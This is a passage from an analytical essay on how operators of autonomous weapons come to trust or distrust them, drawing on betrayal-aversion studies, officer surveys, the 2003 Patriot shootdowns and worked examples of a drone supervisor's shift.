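Ordering people to rely on a weapon does not make them trust it. A supervisor might run the drones for a whole shift, as instructed, while expecting them to hit the wrong vehicle. This mistrust may be well founded if, say, the drones have already confused drainage pipes with launch tubes. Failing to rely on a system that works is a different mistake, and people can make it with or without mistrusting the system. One supervisor might abort every attack because they dislike computers, while another who trusts the drones might abort a sound attack after misreading the screen.

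Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, divides trust further, following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. They studied how ordinary people use words for trust and found four groups of meanings: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Performance trust is based on reliability and capability, which are mostly what people want from machines. Moral trust is based on sincerity and ethics, which people also expect from one another.

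One system can deserve more performance trust than another but less moral trust. Wood describes a system that reliably guides weapons into enemy vehicles but does not factor in nearby civilians, and another that strikes less reliably because its safeguards block some attacks. Asking which is more trustworthy overall makes little sense. An army unit fighting another army might trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would not want near them.

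By Baier's standard, a drone that kills the wrong person has disappointed its supervisor but not betrayed them, because it made no promise and has no loyalty to break. Wood also finds it unclear how an AI could be sincere. The people behind the drone can betray the supervisor, though, for example by hiding a known fault. Supervisors may not feel the difference between disappointment and betrayal as clearly as philosophers draw it, because people sometimes react to a faulty safety device as if it had betrayed them.

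### Betrayal aversion

In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. With the first airbag, a driver in a serious crash had a 2 per cent chance of dying. With the second, the driver had a 1 per cent chance of dying from the crash and a further 0.01 per cent chance of being killed by the airbag itself. Most people chose the first, although about 200 out of 10,000 drivers in serious crashes would die with it, compared with 101 with the second.

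When Koehler and Gershoff offered similar risks without a safety device that might kill its owner, participants preferred the smaller risk, so they had not misunderstood the numbers. The researchers used the term betrayal aversion for people's willingness to accept a greater danger to avoid harm from something meant to protect them.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later used this result as an example of a moral rule of thumb that can mislead people. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) accept that people often use such rules but defend this one. One argument for it is that protectors would have less reason to be careful if people treated harm from a protector like any other harm. But a driver who chooses the first airbag nearly doubles their risk of dying.

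Betrayal aversion also affects how people gamble with money. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) gave people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States a risky choice. Chance determined the outcome for some participants and another person determined it for others, with the same payoffs and probabilities. Participants stated the lowest probability of a good outcome at which they would take the risk, and they required a higher probability when a person determined the outcome.

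Some of this difference could come from a general dislike of losses. A later experiment avoided this problem by keeping the probability of betrayal fixed and varying whether people could find out that they had been betrayed. People invested about a third less when they could find out. Operators usually will find out, since reviewing strikes is part of their job.

Nobody seems to have tested whether operators experience a weapon's mistake as bad luck or as betrayal. The airbag experiment suggests that an object can provoke a feeling of betrayal if its purpose is to protect. It therefore matters how armies present autonomous weapons to their operators. A supervisor who was told that the machine would spare them the burden of killing, and then watches it kill a lorry driver, may feel worse than a pilot who never expected any protection.

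### What soldiers say about armed machines

Officers trust military AI less when it acts without human control. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, and the number of civilians it killed. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

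| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Highest precision offered | 0.70 |
| Highest risk to civilians | 0.47 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

Trust was lower still when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes, but civilian casualties lowered it much more. After controlling for the other features, Lushenko found that full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with shared control, while the highest level of civilian casualties reduced it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The officers knew these casualty figures when they rated their trust, whereas a supervisor has to decide whether to rely on a weapon before knowing whom it will kill.

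Lushenko defines trust as expecting a technology to perform reliably, so the survey was meant to measure only trust in performance. Some officers seem to have considered more than reliability. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Another wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", partly to make up for the lack of someone to blame.

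The sample was small. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports nearly 100 good responses and more than 800 ratings. It calls this a convenience sample that does not represent the US military.

Soldiers lower down the ranks disagree widely about lethal autonomous weapons. For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected answers at US Army exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. Eighty-eight people, most of them American soldiers, wrote about these weapons. Some would never use one, some would accept one if a human gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let the AI identify, target and attack by itself. They were generally more comfortable with AI that only searched or watched.

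The soldiers also wanted the weapon to tell friend from foe correctly at least 90 per cent of the time, and some demanded complete accuracy and no risk of friendly fire. A separate group of 22 required, on average, a confidence score of 70 to 80 per cent before they would act on an AI's output. If such scores are accurate, a target rated at 75 per cent will be the wrong one a quarter of the time. The two groups answered different questions, so their answers do not necessarily conflict, but some respondents may have treated a confidence score as a safer guide than it is.

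Mezzacappa and colleagues call their results preliminary and recommend that future surveys ask about specific weapons that soldiers have used, because many of these answers were speculation. The same caution applies to the war-college officers, who rated imaginary systems. People who say they would never trust an autonomous weapon might come to trust one, perhaps too readily, after watching it work for a month.

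### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance warrants. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when following it would have been better.

Two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, published in 2024, show how strong automation bias can be when lives seem to be at stake. Participants pretended to operate an armed drone. They briefly saw a series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to decide from memory whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

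These participants were not soldiers, and military training may make people less credulous. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

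In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the general public. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. They seem to have cared about evidence that the advice was good, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

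Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about the same rate as the public. This figure is probably too high, because it is based on 516 trials, roughly the number expected if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the cadet and the AI already agreed. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers say that people may have kept their first answer because they were confident in themselves rather than because they distrusted the machine.

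The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because Kahn's cadets could check the advice against the aircraft on the screen in the easier rounds, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check it against. A supervisor with a clear camera picture is more like the cadets, and one who sees only a confidence score is more like Holbrook's participants. Kahn and colleagues cannot say whether military training, knowledge of AI or something else made the cadets more careful.

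Neither study tested the mistake that a supervisor on the loop is most likely to make, which is failing to intervene because no alert appears. Participants had to respond to advice instead. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Supervisors may therefore stop watching a weapon once they have seen it work reliably.

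### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen. On 23 March a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In the first case, the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading for the battery. The system sent the aircraft an electronic identification request but received no reply confirming it was friendly, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed without alerting its crew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They believed they were under attack and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

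The British inquiry found several causes besides the failed equipment. The Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered many types found worldwide instead of only those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

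In the second case, the system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, the former US soldier Paul Scharre describes how an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired two missiles once the launchers were ready. The crew had in effect moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, apparently without realising that readying the launchers would let the system fire.

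A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. This makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But during the main fighting, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, about one for every 4,500 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, the system was likely to misclassify one eventually, even if such errors were very rare.

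The crews trusted the machine because their instructors had taught them to, not because they were lazy. In the first case, they also had little other information. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, later argued that an automated weapon operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The shootdowns also made other people mistrust the weapon. Shortly after the first one, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. If pilots are frightened enough to attack a system meant to protect them, its owners have a serious problem even when the system works.

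The published findings of the British inquiry and the task force cover equipment, procedures and training, but not how the Patriot crews fared afterwards. The crews had good reason to feel that their army had let them down, because it had taught them to trust a system that gave them false information. They could also have blamed themselves, or believed they had had no alternative.

Too little trust in a machine can also cause deaths. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead. Training the Patriot crews to be more sceptical would have been sensible, but teaching operators to distrust automation in general would have made a disaster like this one more likely.

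In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both of the jet's crew members ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, blamed too little joint training with the carrier group and the cruiser crew's failure to speak up forcefully enough. People decided to fire, so the case is less informative about autonomy, but it suggests that when a screen shows an incoming missile, crew members can find it as hard to challenge a superior as to challenge the machine.

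### How doubt spreads to the organisation

A supervisor's doubts may begin with one rule in the software. Suppose the drones' target profile gives a higher score to any vehicle that drives at night without lights. The supervisor learns that farmers in the valley switch off their headlights because they fear air attacks. The supervisor thinks it is unfair that this precaution makes the farmers more likely to be killed.

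The supervisor reports the problem, and a staff officer replies that the profile passed its tests. A month later the supervisor discovers that the staff had known about the farmers all along and kept the rule because it caught more launchers. The supervisor may wonder what else the army has kept quiet about and whether it will protect those who report mistakes.

Longo attributes a similar idea to later work by Molendijk and colleagues. Operators who begin to doubt that a system's criteria are fair may grow generally distrustful of the organisation that asked them to rely on it. If the organisation has also deceived them about something this serious, their situation fits Shay's idea of moral injury as betrayal by a legitimate authority. This would explain how an accurate weapon could still harm its operator, who might agree that the drones are good at finding launchers but object to how they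 do it.

No study has followed operators to measure how often doubt spreads this way. Many people can dislike a piece of equipment without turning against their employer, and soldiers often complain about headquarters while trusting their own unit. Lushenko's survey offers some indirect evidence that trust in machines is connected to trust in institutions. Officers trusted AI more when it was subject to national or international regulation, even though it was no better at its task. Bad institutions could therefore plausibly make people trust a machine less.

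The organisation's response to the first doubt is probably decisive. Longo draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie to distinguish people who fail because of overload or lack of competence, people who culpably break a rule, and people who reasonably disagree with the rule. The supervisor who objects to the headlight rule is in the third group. An army that retrains this supervisor treats a moral objection as incompetence, while one that disciplines them treats it as disobedience. In either case, the supervisor would conclude that nobody is interested in whether the objection is right.

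Armies could also create distrust by monitoring their operators. Longo warns that if adaptive systems track operators' mental states to detect fatigue, managers might later use the data to decide on promotion or discipline. The army would know a great deal about the operator, who might still be unable to find out why the machine had taken over a task. An operator who accepted the monitoring as care and later sees the readings in a performance review has good reason to feel betrayed, even if the weapon has never made a mistake.

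### Explanations and failure drills

One common proposal is to have the weapon explain its choices. Soldiers in Mezzacappa and colleagues' survey asked for weapons that show their status, their conclusions and how they reached them. An explanation might show that a vehicle scored 96 per cent mainly because of six long tubes on its back. The supervisor could then look for signs that the tubes were drainage pipes.

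Wood is less optimistic about explanations. An explanation can be as hard to understand as the system itself, and a supervisor who doubts the system has little reason to believe its explanations of itself. Wrong or misleading explanations may damage trust more than having none, while plausible ones can give operators a false sense of security. People also trust one another without being able to see into each other's minds. Wood concludes that explanations can help but cannot replace experience with the system.

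Explanations also take time to read, so a supervisor with five seconds may do better with a plain warning that two sensors disagree. Longo recommends displays that show conflicting data and the limits of the model's confidence instead of merging everything into a single score or colour. This would probably make supervisors less comfortable, but they would be more likely to have doubts about the right vehicles.

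Training on known failures addresses the main weakness that the British inquiry found in the Patriot crew's preparation. Instructors could show supervisors pipe lorries, buses with roof racks and vehicles under camouflage nets, and let them find out which ones the drones misidentify. They could also include attacks where the drones have identified the target correctly but the picture looks odd, so that trainees do not learn to abort by default. Mezzacappa and colleagues' respondents wanted similar information, including the weapon's success and failure rates on past missions and independent tests.

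The West Point experiment gives some reason to think this could work, since the cadets took account of how much their adviser had been tested. But drills can cover only failures that somebody has already found. An army that presents its list of known failures as complete would leave its supervisors more exposed to a failure that isn't on it, and would give them good reason to feel wronged when one occurs.

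### The handler model

Wood proposes that armies stop calling people the "users" of autonomous weapons and treat them as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A dog is trainable and usually reliable, but nobody can tell exactly why it acts as it does, and it may disobey. A good handler has spent enough time with the dog to sense when it is likely to misbehave, and keeps it on the leash at those times.

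Under this comparison, operators would act as handlers, and their job would start while engineers train the AI. They would see the data it learns from and try to trick it into making mistakes. In the field they would decide whether the system was safe to release, and would have to halt a strike they thought too dangerous. Afterwards they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have some say in how to retrain the system. The supervisor of the drones would then work with a profile they had helped to test, instead of one that arrived in a file.

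This would probably reduce mistrust for good reasons, because handlers would know more about the weapon and could get its faults fixed. They would also be less likely to feel the army had imposed the weapon on them. Wood's reliance on "gut feelings" is the weak point. In a note, Wood concedes that familiarity may increase owners' trust in their pets without making them better at predicting what the animals will do. A handler could likewise grow fond of a drone without being able to tell when it was about to fail.

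Drones are also harder to read than dogs. A frightened dog may flatten its ears, but a drone that has confused pipes with launch tubes can fly as normal. Wood points out that networked weapons, unlike dogs, can spread a single error across many machines. A software update may also change how all of them behave overnight. Handlers would need to get to know the system again after every major update, and an army at war may not give them the time.

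Under the model, handlers are also responsible for whatever the AI does. This is fair if they can refuse in practice to release it. If a commander overrules them, or a fault is invisible from the control station, they become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they could not prevent.

Handlers may also develop the wrong kind of trust. Wood wants them to regard the AI as a partner, although it is not an agent, and hopes for a camaraderie that goes beyond trust in its performance. Mezzacappa and colleagues found that soldiers expected autonomous weapons to make them more effective but did not see them as teammates or "battle buddies". The soldiers' attitude may be healthier. People who learn to treat a weapon as a comrade are more likely to feel betrayed when it kills a child, and the weapon cannot sincerely explain itself or apologise.

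Wood recognises the danger of handlers becoming attached to their machines, as bomb-disposal teams have to their robots, mainly because handlers must be willing to lose them. Wood suggests letting handlers get to know the AI program and then loading it into replaceable drones, so that losing a drone does not mean losing the partner. This might stop people from dying to save equipment, but it would not help a handler whose AI partner has attacked a bus.

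Wood acknowledges that the proposal is a sketch, and nobody has shown that it improves decisions or wellbeing. Armies could adopt its practical parts, especially early involvement and the right to refuse, without asking anyone to think of a weapon as a colleague.

### When mistrust is warranted

Reducing mistrust makes sense only when it is excessive. A supervisor who keeps aborting justified attacks may leave enemy launchers free to fire on friendly troops, and probably finds the work distressing. Showing this supervisor the drones' record, and letting them test it for themselves, could help both them and the troops. If the record is bad, the same supervisor may be the only person who can stop the drones from attacking another lorry driver.

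Betrayal aversion may have a similar use. Aimone and Houser (2011) found in laboratory experiments that people reciprocated more in groups with betrayal-averse members, possibly because people behave better when they know that others will not tolerate betrayal. Similarly, a weapons manufacturer might be more open about faults if it expected operators to reject its products after a cover-up. But soldiers usually cannot refuse equipment, so their mistrust will put pressure on the manufacturer only if the army listens to them.

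Mistrust is probably worst for operators when they can't act on it, because each attack then requires them to rely on something they believe may kill the wrong people. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may also approve weapons they do not trust themselves. If a commander does this and assures the person supervising the drones that they are reliable, the commander has deceived that person.

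The commander could instead fix the profile, narrow the search area or keep the drones away from the valley until someone has dealt with the headlight rule. If the drones have to fly that night anyway, the commander can tell the supervisor that the doubt is justified, explain why the mission is going ahead and put the decision in writing under the commander's own name. The supervisor would still be working with a weapon they mistrust, but would have no reason to think their commander had lied to them.

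## The operator who fires and the operator who supervises, compared

Drone pilots can also feel powerless, blame themselves and lose trust in their superiors. Showing that autonomy would make operators worse off therefore requires comparing the two jobs, because supervisors of autonomous weapons could suffer in the same ways without being worse off than drone pilots.

Molendijk and colleagues attempted this comparison in their abstract for the Asser Institute by rereading Rauch and Ansari's study of drone personnel. They sorted its findings under control, responsibility and trust, and considered how they would differ for someone who supervises autonomous armed drones from afar. They preferred this to the thought experiments common in the debate because it starts from the experience of real personnel.

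The abstract names three burdens that might persist and one that could ease, but it doesn't name the new problems its authors expect. The best candidates are three risks described in a chapter they published in 2026, according to a summary by Longo. Peperkamp commented on an earlier version of that summary. The table gives the likely reason for each prediction.

| Burden | Prediction for a supervisor | Likely reason |
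|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the target through the screen | Might persist | The supervisor still watches the people below |
| Living in two worlds | Might persist | The supervisor still goes home after each shift |
| Killing a defenceless enemy | Might persist | The enemy still cannot reach the supervisor |
| Making life-or-death decisions | Could ease | The weapon selects the target |
| Sudden powerlessness | Probably new | A full screen gives an illusion of control until the sensors fail |
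| A sense of moral failure without fault | Probably new | The supervisor feels remorse although nobody holds them responsible |
| Distrust of the organisation | Probably new | The supervisor doubts that the weapon's criteria are fair |

### The burdens that might persist

Living in two worlds and killing a defenceless enemy both result from distance, so they depend mainly on where the army puts its operators. One of Rauch and Ansari's participants drove 20 minutes between the war and home. A supervisor at the same base would make the same drive, whether a person or a machine had selected the targets.

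But the operator of an autonomous weapon need not be far away. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander imagines an operator who launches a swarm from another continent and watches the attack on a screen, but also an infantry squad that sends an autonomous robot ahead as its "point man". The squad's members are in danger and live among comrades, so they would have much less reason to feel like commuters or executioners. Molendijk and colleagues compare two kinds of remote operator, which is a good way to isolate the effect of autonomy, but their predictions do not carry over to the squad.

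Closeness to the target is the least certain of the three. Rauch and Ansari's diarists came to know people by watching them for a long time. A supervisor of many drones would switch between pictures and might see each target for only a few seconds. They would probably not learn when a man drove to the mosque or which children were his, although they could still see his body when they reviewed the strike. That would be horrible, but it would lack the intimacy that the drone crews described. If other staff did the long surveillance before the drones took off, those staff would be the ones who felt close to the targets.

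### Losing the moment of firing

The best evidence that supervision could be easier comes from what pilots write about firing. One of Rauch and Ansari's diarists described a pounding heart on releasing the trigger, "great joy" at the thought of doing something good, and, if the crew had got it wrong, a horror and sadness that would not leave the body. A supervisor never has to release a missile. Riesen's argument for autonomous weapons depends on that relief, and on nothing equally bad taking its place.

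The supervisor may lose the joy as well. Another participant in the same study knew "no better feeling" than firing on insurgents to protect American troops. Pride in protecting others helped make the work bearable for drone crews. Berberian and colleagues found that people in a flight simulator felt less that they had caused an outcome when a machine produced it. If the same is true of supervisors, they may not feel that they have saved anyone when their drones save a convoy.

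Drone pilots also share the decision to fire with many other people. Rauch and Ansari cite an estimate that keeping one drone in operation around the clock takes four aircraft and 210 people, including 14 pilots, 14 sensor operators and 56 intelligence analysts. Several of them help to identify a target, and lawyers may advise until the last moment. If pilots still suffer despite sharing the decision, part of their distress must come from something else, such as releasing the missile or watching it land. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon would no longer release the missile but might still watch it land.

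A supervisor might also have no colleague who saw the same strike, since armies want autonomous weapons partly because the weapons need fewer people. A pilot who lies awake after a mistake can at least talk to a sensor operator who was there.

More people and more time do not guarantee a better decision, however. In February 2010 an American drone crew tracked three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for hours before missiles struck them, killing 23 civilians and wounding 12. The sensor operator had earlier remarked, "more dudes, more chances", but no longer felt comfortable about shooting after women and children appeared on the screen. A supervisor of an autonomous weapon would not have had hours of their own remarks to regret, but would have known less about why the strike had happened and might have found it harder to explain to themselves or anyone else.

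### How new the new burdens are

Drone personnel already report versions of all three risks in Longo's summary. One diarist was "very ashamed" that the programme counted any male over 12 as a combatant. Another participant described ticking off fixed criteria and doubting that the result was just. Some asked their superiors for help, but the superiors showed no interest, and others heard they should "man up". A diarist who had "no influence to make this a better place of work" just did the job and thought about the pay.

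Autonomy would therefore increase or reduce these burdens rather than create them. Doubts about criteria could become harder to live with. A crew member who thinks a figure on the screen is a child can say so before anyone fires, but an autonomous weapon may apply the same criterion and attack before its supervisor has looked. Powerlessness could also come on more suddenly, since a pilot who steers one aircraft is likely to notice quickly when it stops responding, while a supervisor may not.

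The overlap also supports the method. If pilots already distrust an organisation whose criteria they think unfair, expecting the same of supervisors is only a small extrapolation.

### How far pilots resemble supervisors

Molendijk and colleagues predict how supervisors will fare from what their job has in common with that of pilots. If going home every evening troubles pilots, it will probably trouble supervisors, who will also go home every evening. This reasoning works when researchers have correctly identified what troubles pilots and the supervisor's job still includes it.

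Alexander defends similar reasoning by comparing it to the way engineers study how a structure might fail before anyone builds it. The comparison is fair, but engineers usually know how much weight their steel can carry, while nobody knows how much each burden adds to an operator's distress. Devitt also notes in *Bad, mad, and cooked* that most remote pilots do their job without suffering moral injury or PTSD, so most supervisors may be able to bear a burden that persists. Rereading the diaries can therefore identify likely troubles, but it cannot show whether an operator's total distress would rise or fall.

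One difference that could overturn the predictions is the number of weapons each person is responsible for. A pilot flies one aircraft at a time with a crew, while a supervisor may be responsible for dozens of weapons. The supervisor then has less attention to give each target and many more attacks to live with.

Rauch and Ansari's participants had hours or weeks to form a view of the people they watched. If an attack takes five seconds, the supervisor has no time to become attached to anyone, but also no time to reach a judgement they could later defend. Longo cites research showing that automation can increase mental effort, because people must interpret opaque outputs and watch for failures. Other work Longo cites links passive monitoring to lower awareness of the situation and less readiness to step in. A supervisor might therefore be both tired and out of practice when an attack goes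 wrong.

The operators of some weapons cannot see the target. A crew that launches a Harpy might not learn until the next day that it hit a radar, and might never learn who was standing beside the radar. The crew would not have the closeness that comes from watching a target on a screen. The ladybird experiment gives some reason to expect that they would feel a little better as a result, but the students who took part remotely could still see what they were doing. People who do not know whom they killed might put it out of their minds, or they might imagine the worst. Diaries kept by people who saw everything are a poor guide to which is more likely.

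Researchers could also study the crews of air defences such as the Phalanx and the Patriot, who have supervised automatic weapons for decades. Unlike drone supervisors, they are in danger themselves, rarely fire and mostly aim at missiles, but they know what it is like to have only seconds to stop a machine. According to Alexander, the only existing data on distress from such new military technology come from drone crews. Interviews with air-defence crews about false alarms and near misses would fill part of the gap. A burden found in both groups might well affect supervisors of autonomous drones too, while one found only among drone pilots would more likely come from watching targets on camera or commuting between combat and home.

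### Forty attacks in one shift

An invented example shows how much the number of attacks matters. The supervisor of the drones on the road oversees 40 attacks in a shift, and each has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target, regardless of what happens in the others. The expected number of errors is 40 × 0.05, or 2. The chance that all 40 attacks hit the right target is 0.95^40, about 13 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 87 per cent. Nearly a third of such shifts would have three or more errors.

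If the supervisor stops half of the errors, the chance of a wrong hit falls to 2.5 per cent per attack, and the expected number of wrong hits over 40 attacks falls to one. The chance of at least one wrong hit is still 1 − 0.975^40, or about 64 per cent. A pilot who carries out a single attack with the original error rate has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target. To reduce the chance of a wrong hit over a whole shift to 5 per cent, the supervisor would have to stop more than 97 per cent of the errors.

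A supervisor who tries to stop errors can also abort correct attacks. If they catch half the errors but wrongly abort one in ten correct attacks, they will on average spare one wrong target and let nearly four launchers escape. A supervisor who aborts more readily will have fewer wrongful deaths to regret, but more of their comrades may die.

The supervisor plays a smaller part in each attack than a pilot does, but probably has more deaths to live with. Autonomy could still reduce the total distress in the force. Suppose that a correct strike causes a pilot one unit of distress and a mistaken one causes 20. If 40 pilots carry out one attack each and two of the attacks are mistaken, they bear 78 units between them, an average of about two each. If one supervisor oversees all 40 attacks, and is untroubled by the correct strikes but as distressed as a pilot by the mistaken ones, the total falls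 by almost half, to 40 units, but the supervisor bears all of it.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. Drones that share a target profile also share its faults, so their errors will often occur together. In the most extreme case, 19 shifts in 20 have no errors and the remaining one has 40, because the profile is wrong about every target. The expected number of errors is still two per shift. The supervisor would have little to regret for weeks, would learn to trust the drones, and might then face 40 mistaken attacks in a single shift. A button that stops all the drones at once would be more useful here than a veto over each attack, if the supervisor recognised the pattern after the first few mistakes.

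### When different burdens dominate

Small changes to the example alter what would trouble the supervisor most. Suppose first that the drones attack three seconds after they report a match. On the 31st attack the supervisor sees a school bus, reaches for the abort button and is too late. Powerlessness would trouble the supervisor most, because they knew what was about to happen, wanted to prevent it and could not. If they had not recognised the bus until they watched the recording, they would have been no more powerless, but they would probably remember the attack as a mistake they had missed rather than one they had failed to stop.

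On another shift, the supervisor has a full minute to decide. A vehicle looks like a lorry carrying drainage pipes, so they abort the attack. The vehicle is actually a rocket launcher, and ten minutes later it kills two soldiers on the supervisor's own side. Responsibility is the main burden here, because the veto worked as intended and the supervisor chose to use it. An inquiry might find the decision reasonable without relieving the supervisor's tragic remorse. The weapon's design could make this worse, because the supervisor had to press a button to spare the vehicle and may feel that pressing it killed the soldiers. At the next doubtful match, they may be too frightened to abort.

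In 38 of the 40 attacks in the example, on average, the drones find a real launcher and destroy it, and the supervisor watches its crew die. Responsibility is still the most relevant of the three factors, since the supervisor may wonder whether they killed these people or only saw them killed. But it need not weigh heavily, and there is no obvious failure of control or trust. Autonomy has the best chance of helping in these cases. If something troubles the supervisor, it may be the sight itself or the thought that the crew never had a chance, which Enemark treats as a source of moral injury in its own right. The three factors do not cover these sources of distress well.

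Suppose the army tells a supervisor that the drones will fly home if they lose contact. Jamming cuts the link, but the map still shows the drones moving along their predicted paths, so the supervisor takes a minute to notice. When contact returns, the supervisor learns that the drones carried on and destroyed a family's van. The supervisor was powerless while the link was down, but afterwards is likely to feel mainly betrayed, especially if engineers had known that the return function was unreliable. If the army had explained beforehand that the drones would continue, the supervisor would have had less reason to feel deceived and more reason to ask whether they should have launched the drones. The questions that Longo thinks developers should answer include what a swarm does after losing its link and whether the display marks inferred values as inferred.

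### Easing one burden can add to another

Giving the supervisor real control reduces powerlessness but increases the responsibility they feel. If the army replaces the three-second limit with three minutes and a clear picture, the supervisor might stop one of the two expected errors. They will then have examined the other attack and let it through, and the error they caught shows that catching errors was possible. Before the change, they could truthfully have told themselves that nobody could have stopped either one. An army that provides only the extra time may put all the responsibility on the supervisor, which Molendijk warns against.

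An army might try to avoid this by taking responsibility away. After a mistaken strike, a commander could say that the system made the decision and the supervisor was only monitoring it. This protects the supervisor from blame, but it implies that their attention made no difference, even to the attack they stopped an hour earlier. Galliott, whom Alexander quotes, suggests that operators may be "morally injured" when autonomous systems prevent them from overseeing lethal action in line with their own values. It would be better for the commander to distinguish blame from influence by saying that the supervisor was not at fault for the lorry, and that people are alive because the supervisor stopped the attack on the bus.

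Trusting the drones makes supervising them easier but makes failure more painful. Supervisors who trust them can get through 40 attacks without agonising over each one, while those who do not may be exhausted by the twentieth. But trust also encourages people to look less closely. After a serious mistake, a trusting supervisor may feel betrayed by those who vouched for the drones and guilty for having believed them. If the recording shows that a closer look would have revealed the mistake, they will also know that they could have prevented the deaths.

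All of this is prediction, because no study seems to have varied control, responsibility and trust together. An experiment could assign people supervising simulated drones to eight groups, varying whether they have three seconds or three minutes, whether they are told that they or their commander will answer for mistakes, and whether they see an accurate or an exaggerated record of the drones' performance. Researchers could stage the same mistaken strike for every group, ask participants how they felt that day and a month later, and then explain the deception. A simulated death would not affect participants as a real one would, but the experiment could show whether more control increases self-blame and whether an accurate record reduces the sense of betrayal.

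Some measures might help with several burdens at once. If four supervisors shared the 40 attacks, each would have more time to look, and a 40 per cent chance of at least one error, or 22 per cent if they stopped half the errors. But the army would need four times as many supervisors, and the chance that at least one of them had to live with a mistake would fall only if the extra time helped them to stop more errors. Longo also recommends that logs record the reasons available to operators at the time, as well as the outcome. Supervisors could then see what they had been in a position to know, and an inquiry could less easily blame them for what came to light afterwards.
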